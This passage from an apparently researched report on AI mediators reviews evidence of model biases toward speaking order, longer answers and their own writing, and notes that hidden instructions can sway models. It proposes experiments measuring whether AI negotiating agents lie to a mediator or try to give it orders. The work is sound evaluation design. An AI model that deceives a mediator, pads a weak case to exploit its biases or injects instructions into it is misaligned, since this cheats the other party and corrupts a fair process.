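A party may not need to deceive a mediator that already favors it. Hale and Gratch warn that models learn human biases from their training text, which could keep a mediator from being neutral, and that models may take an overly Western view of disputes between cultures. The evidence on more specific biases comes mostly from models that summarize or judge, and a mediator has to do both.

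The order in which parties speak can matter. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that, when summarizing debates, every model tested except GPT-5 treated speakers differently depending on when they spoke. Claude models represented early speakers more accurately, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favored late ones. The bias shrank when the models summarized in stages. A mediator could likewise summarize each side's case separately before comparing them.

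Some evidence suggests that models also favor whoever writes more. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that model judges comparing spoken-dialogue systems had a 17.3% bias toward longer answers, compared with 12.9% for human judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored the answer listed first, by 4.7%. Length is only a rough proxy for eloquence, but AI agents can easily write at length. If a mediator shares this bias, a party can gain by padding a weak case with detail.

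A party built on the same model as the mediator might have an advantage too. *AMEL* (2026), a paper on biases in models' judgments, cites work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showing that models recognize their own writing and rate it more highly. But those models were evaluating text, and a mediator's preference for a writing style might not affect the price it proposes.

Bias can also make some attacks easier than others. For nearly all of the models Gudiño-Rosero tested, hidden instructions changed more statements when the instructions favored the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when they favored those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

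Even a bias about when to intervene could hurt one side. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested when models would step into disputes between people from different cultures. The right moments were spread almost evenly over the conversation, but models that hadn't been fine-tuned strongly preferred early ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the third turn 82% of the time. If two parties alternate, the first has spoken twice by then and the second only once. Fine-tuning removed the bias.

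A developer can check for several of these biases by running a dispute again with the parties' order reversed, or with both sides' messages rewritten in the same plain style. If the proposal changes, the mediator was responding to something other than the parties' interests.

### What the mediator experiments can reveal about lying

In the experiments with AI parties and a mediator, the parties had little opportunity or reason to deceive it.

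| Experiment | What the mediator learned from the parties | Reason to mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and colleagues' trading game | Only whether they accepted its single proposal | None, because the researchers supplied the values |
| ProMediate | The positions they stated in conversation | Some parties had instructions to compete, but nobody measured what they gained |
| AgentMediation | Their claims and their reactions to its draft, though it received the facts separately | Some parties had instructions to put themselves first, but the result counted only acceptances |
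| CoopEval | Their votes on its design and whether they delegated | None, because everyone knew the payoffs |

The parties in ProMediate and AgentMediation could have exaggerated their demands, but the researchers could not have distinguished a false position from a sincere one that the party later gave up. CoopEval's selection for higher payoffs could not have favored good liars, because lying could not raise payoffs in those games.

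A better experiment would vary the parties and the mediator together. It could use Chatterjee and Samuelson's sale, because theorists have worked out what ideal parties would do in it. One group of agents would be told to answer honestly. A second would know the mediator's rule and try to maximize its own gain, and a third would first practice against the same mediator for many rounds.

Each group would face several mediators. One would propose the midpoint. Another would use the incentive-compatible rule, which rejects trades worth less than 1/4. A third would check the seller's cost against invoices. Researchers could also add a mediator that reads free-form messages and measure how much the parties gain by trying to give it orders.

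The researchers would record each party's gain and the difference between its report and its true number. After a lie, they could replay the same sale, changing only the false number to the true one. Comparing each party's gain in the two sales would show whether the lie helped the liar and whether it hurt the other party.

In theory, ideal strategic parties achieve 84% of the possible gains under the midpoint rule, so agents that achieved less would be making mistakes as well as lying, as the seller with a cost of 22.4 did. Under the incentive-compatible rule, agents that kept lying after practice would probably be confused or expect their opponents to lie.

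Varying both the mediator and the parties would also show whether the best mediator changes as the parties get better at lying. The midpoint rule should easily do best when the agents are honest, but no better than the incentive-compatible rule when they are skilled liars. In that case, the mediator that checks invoices could outperform both.
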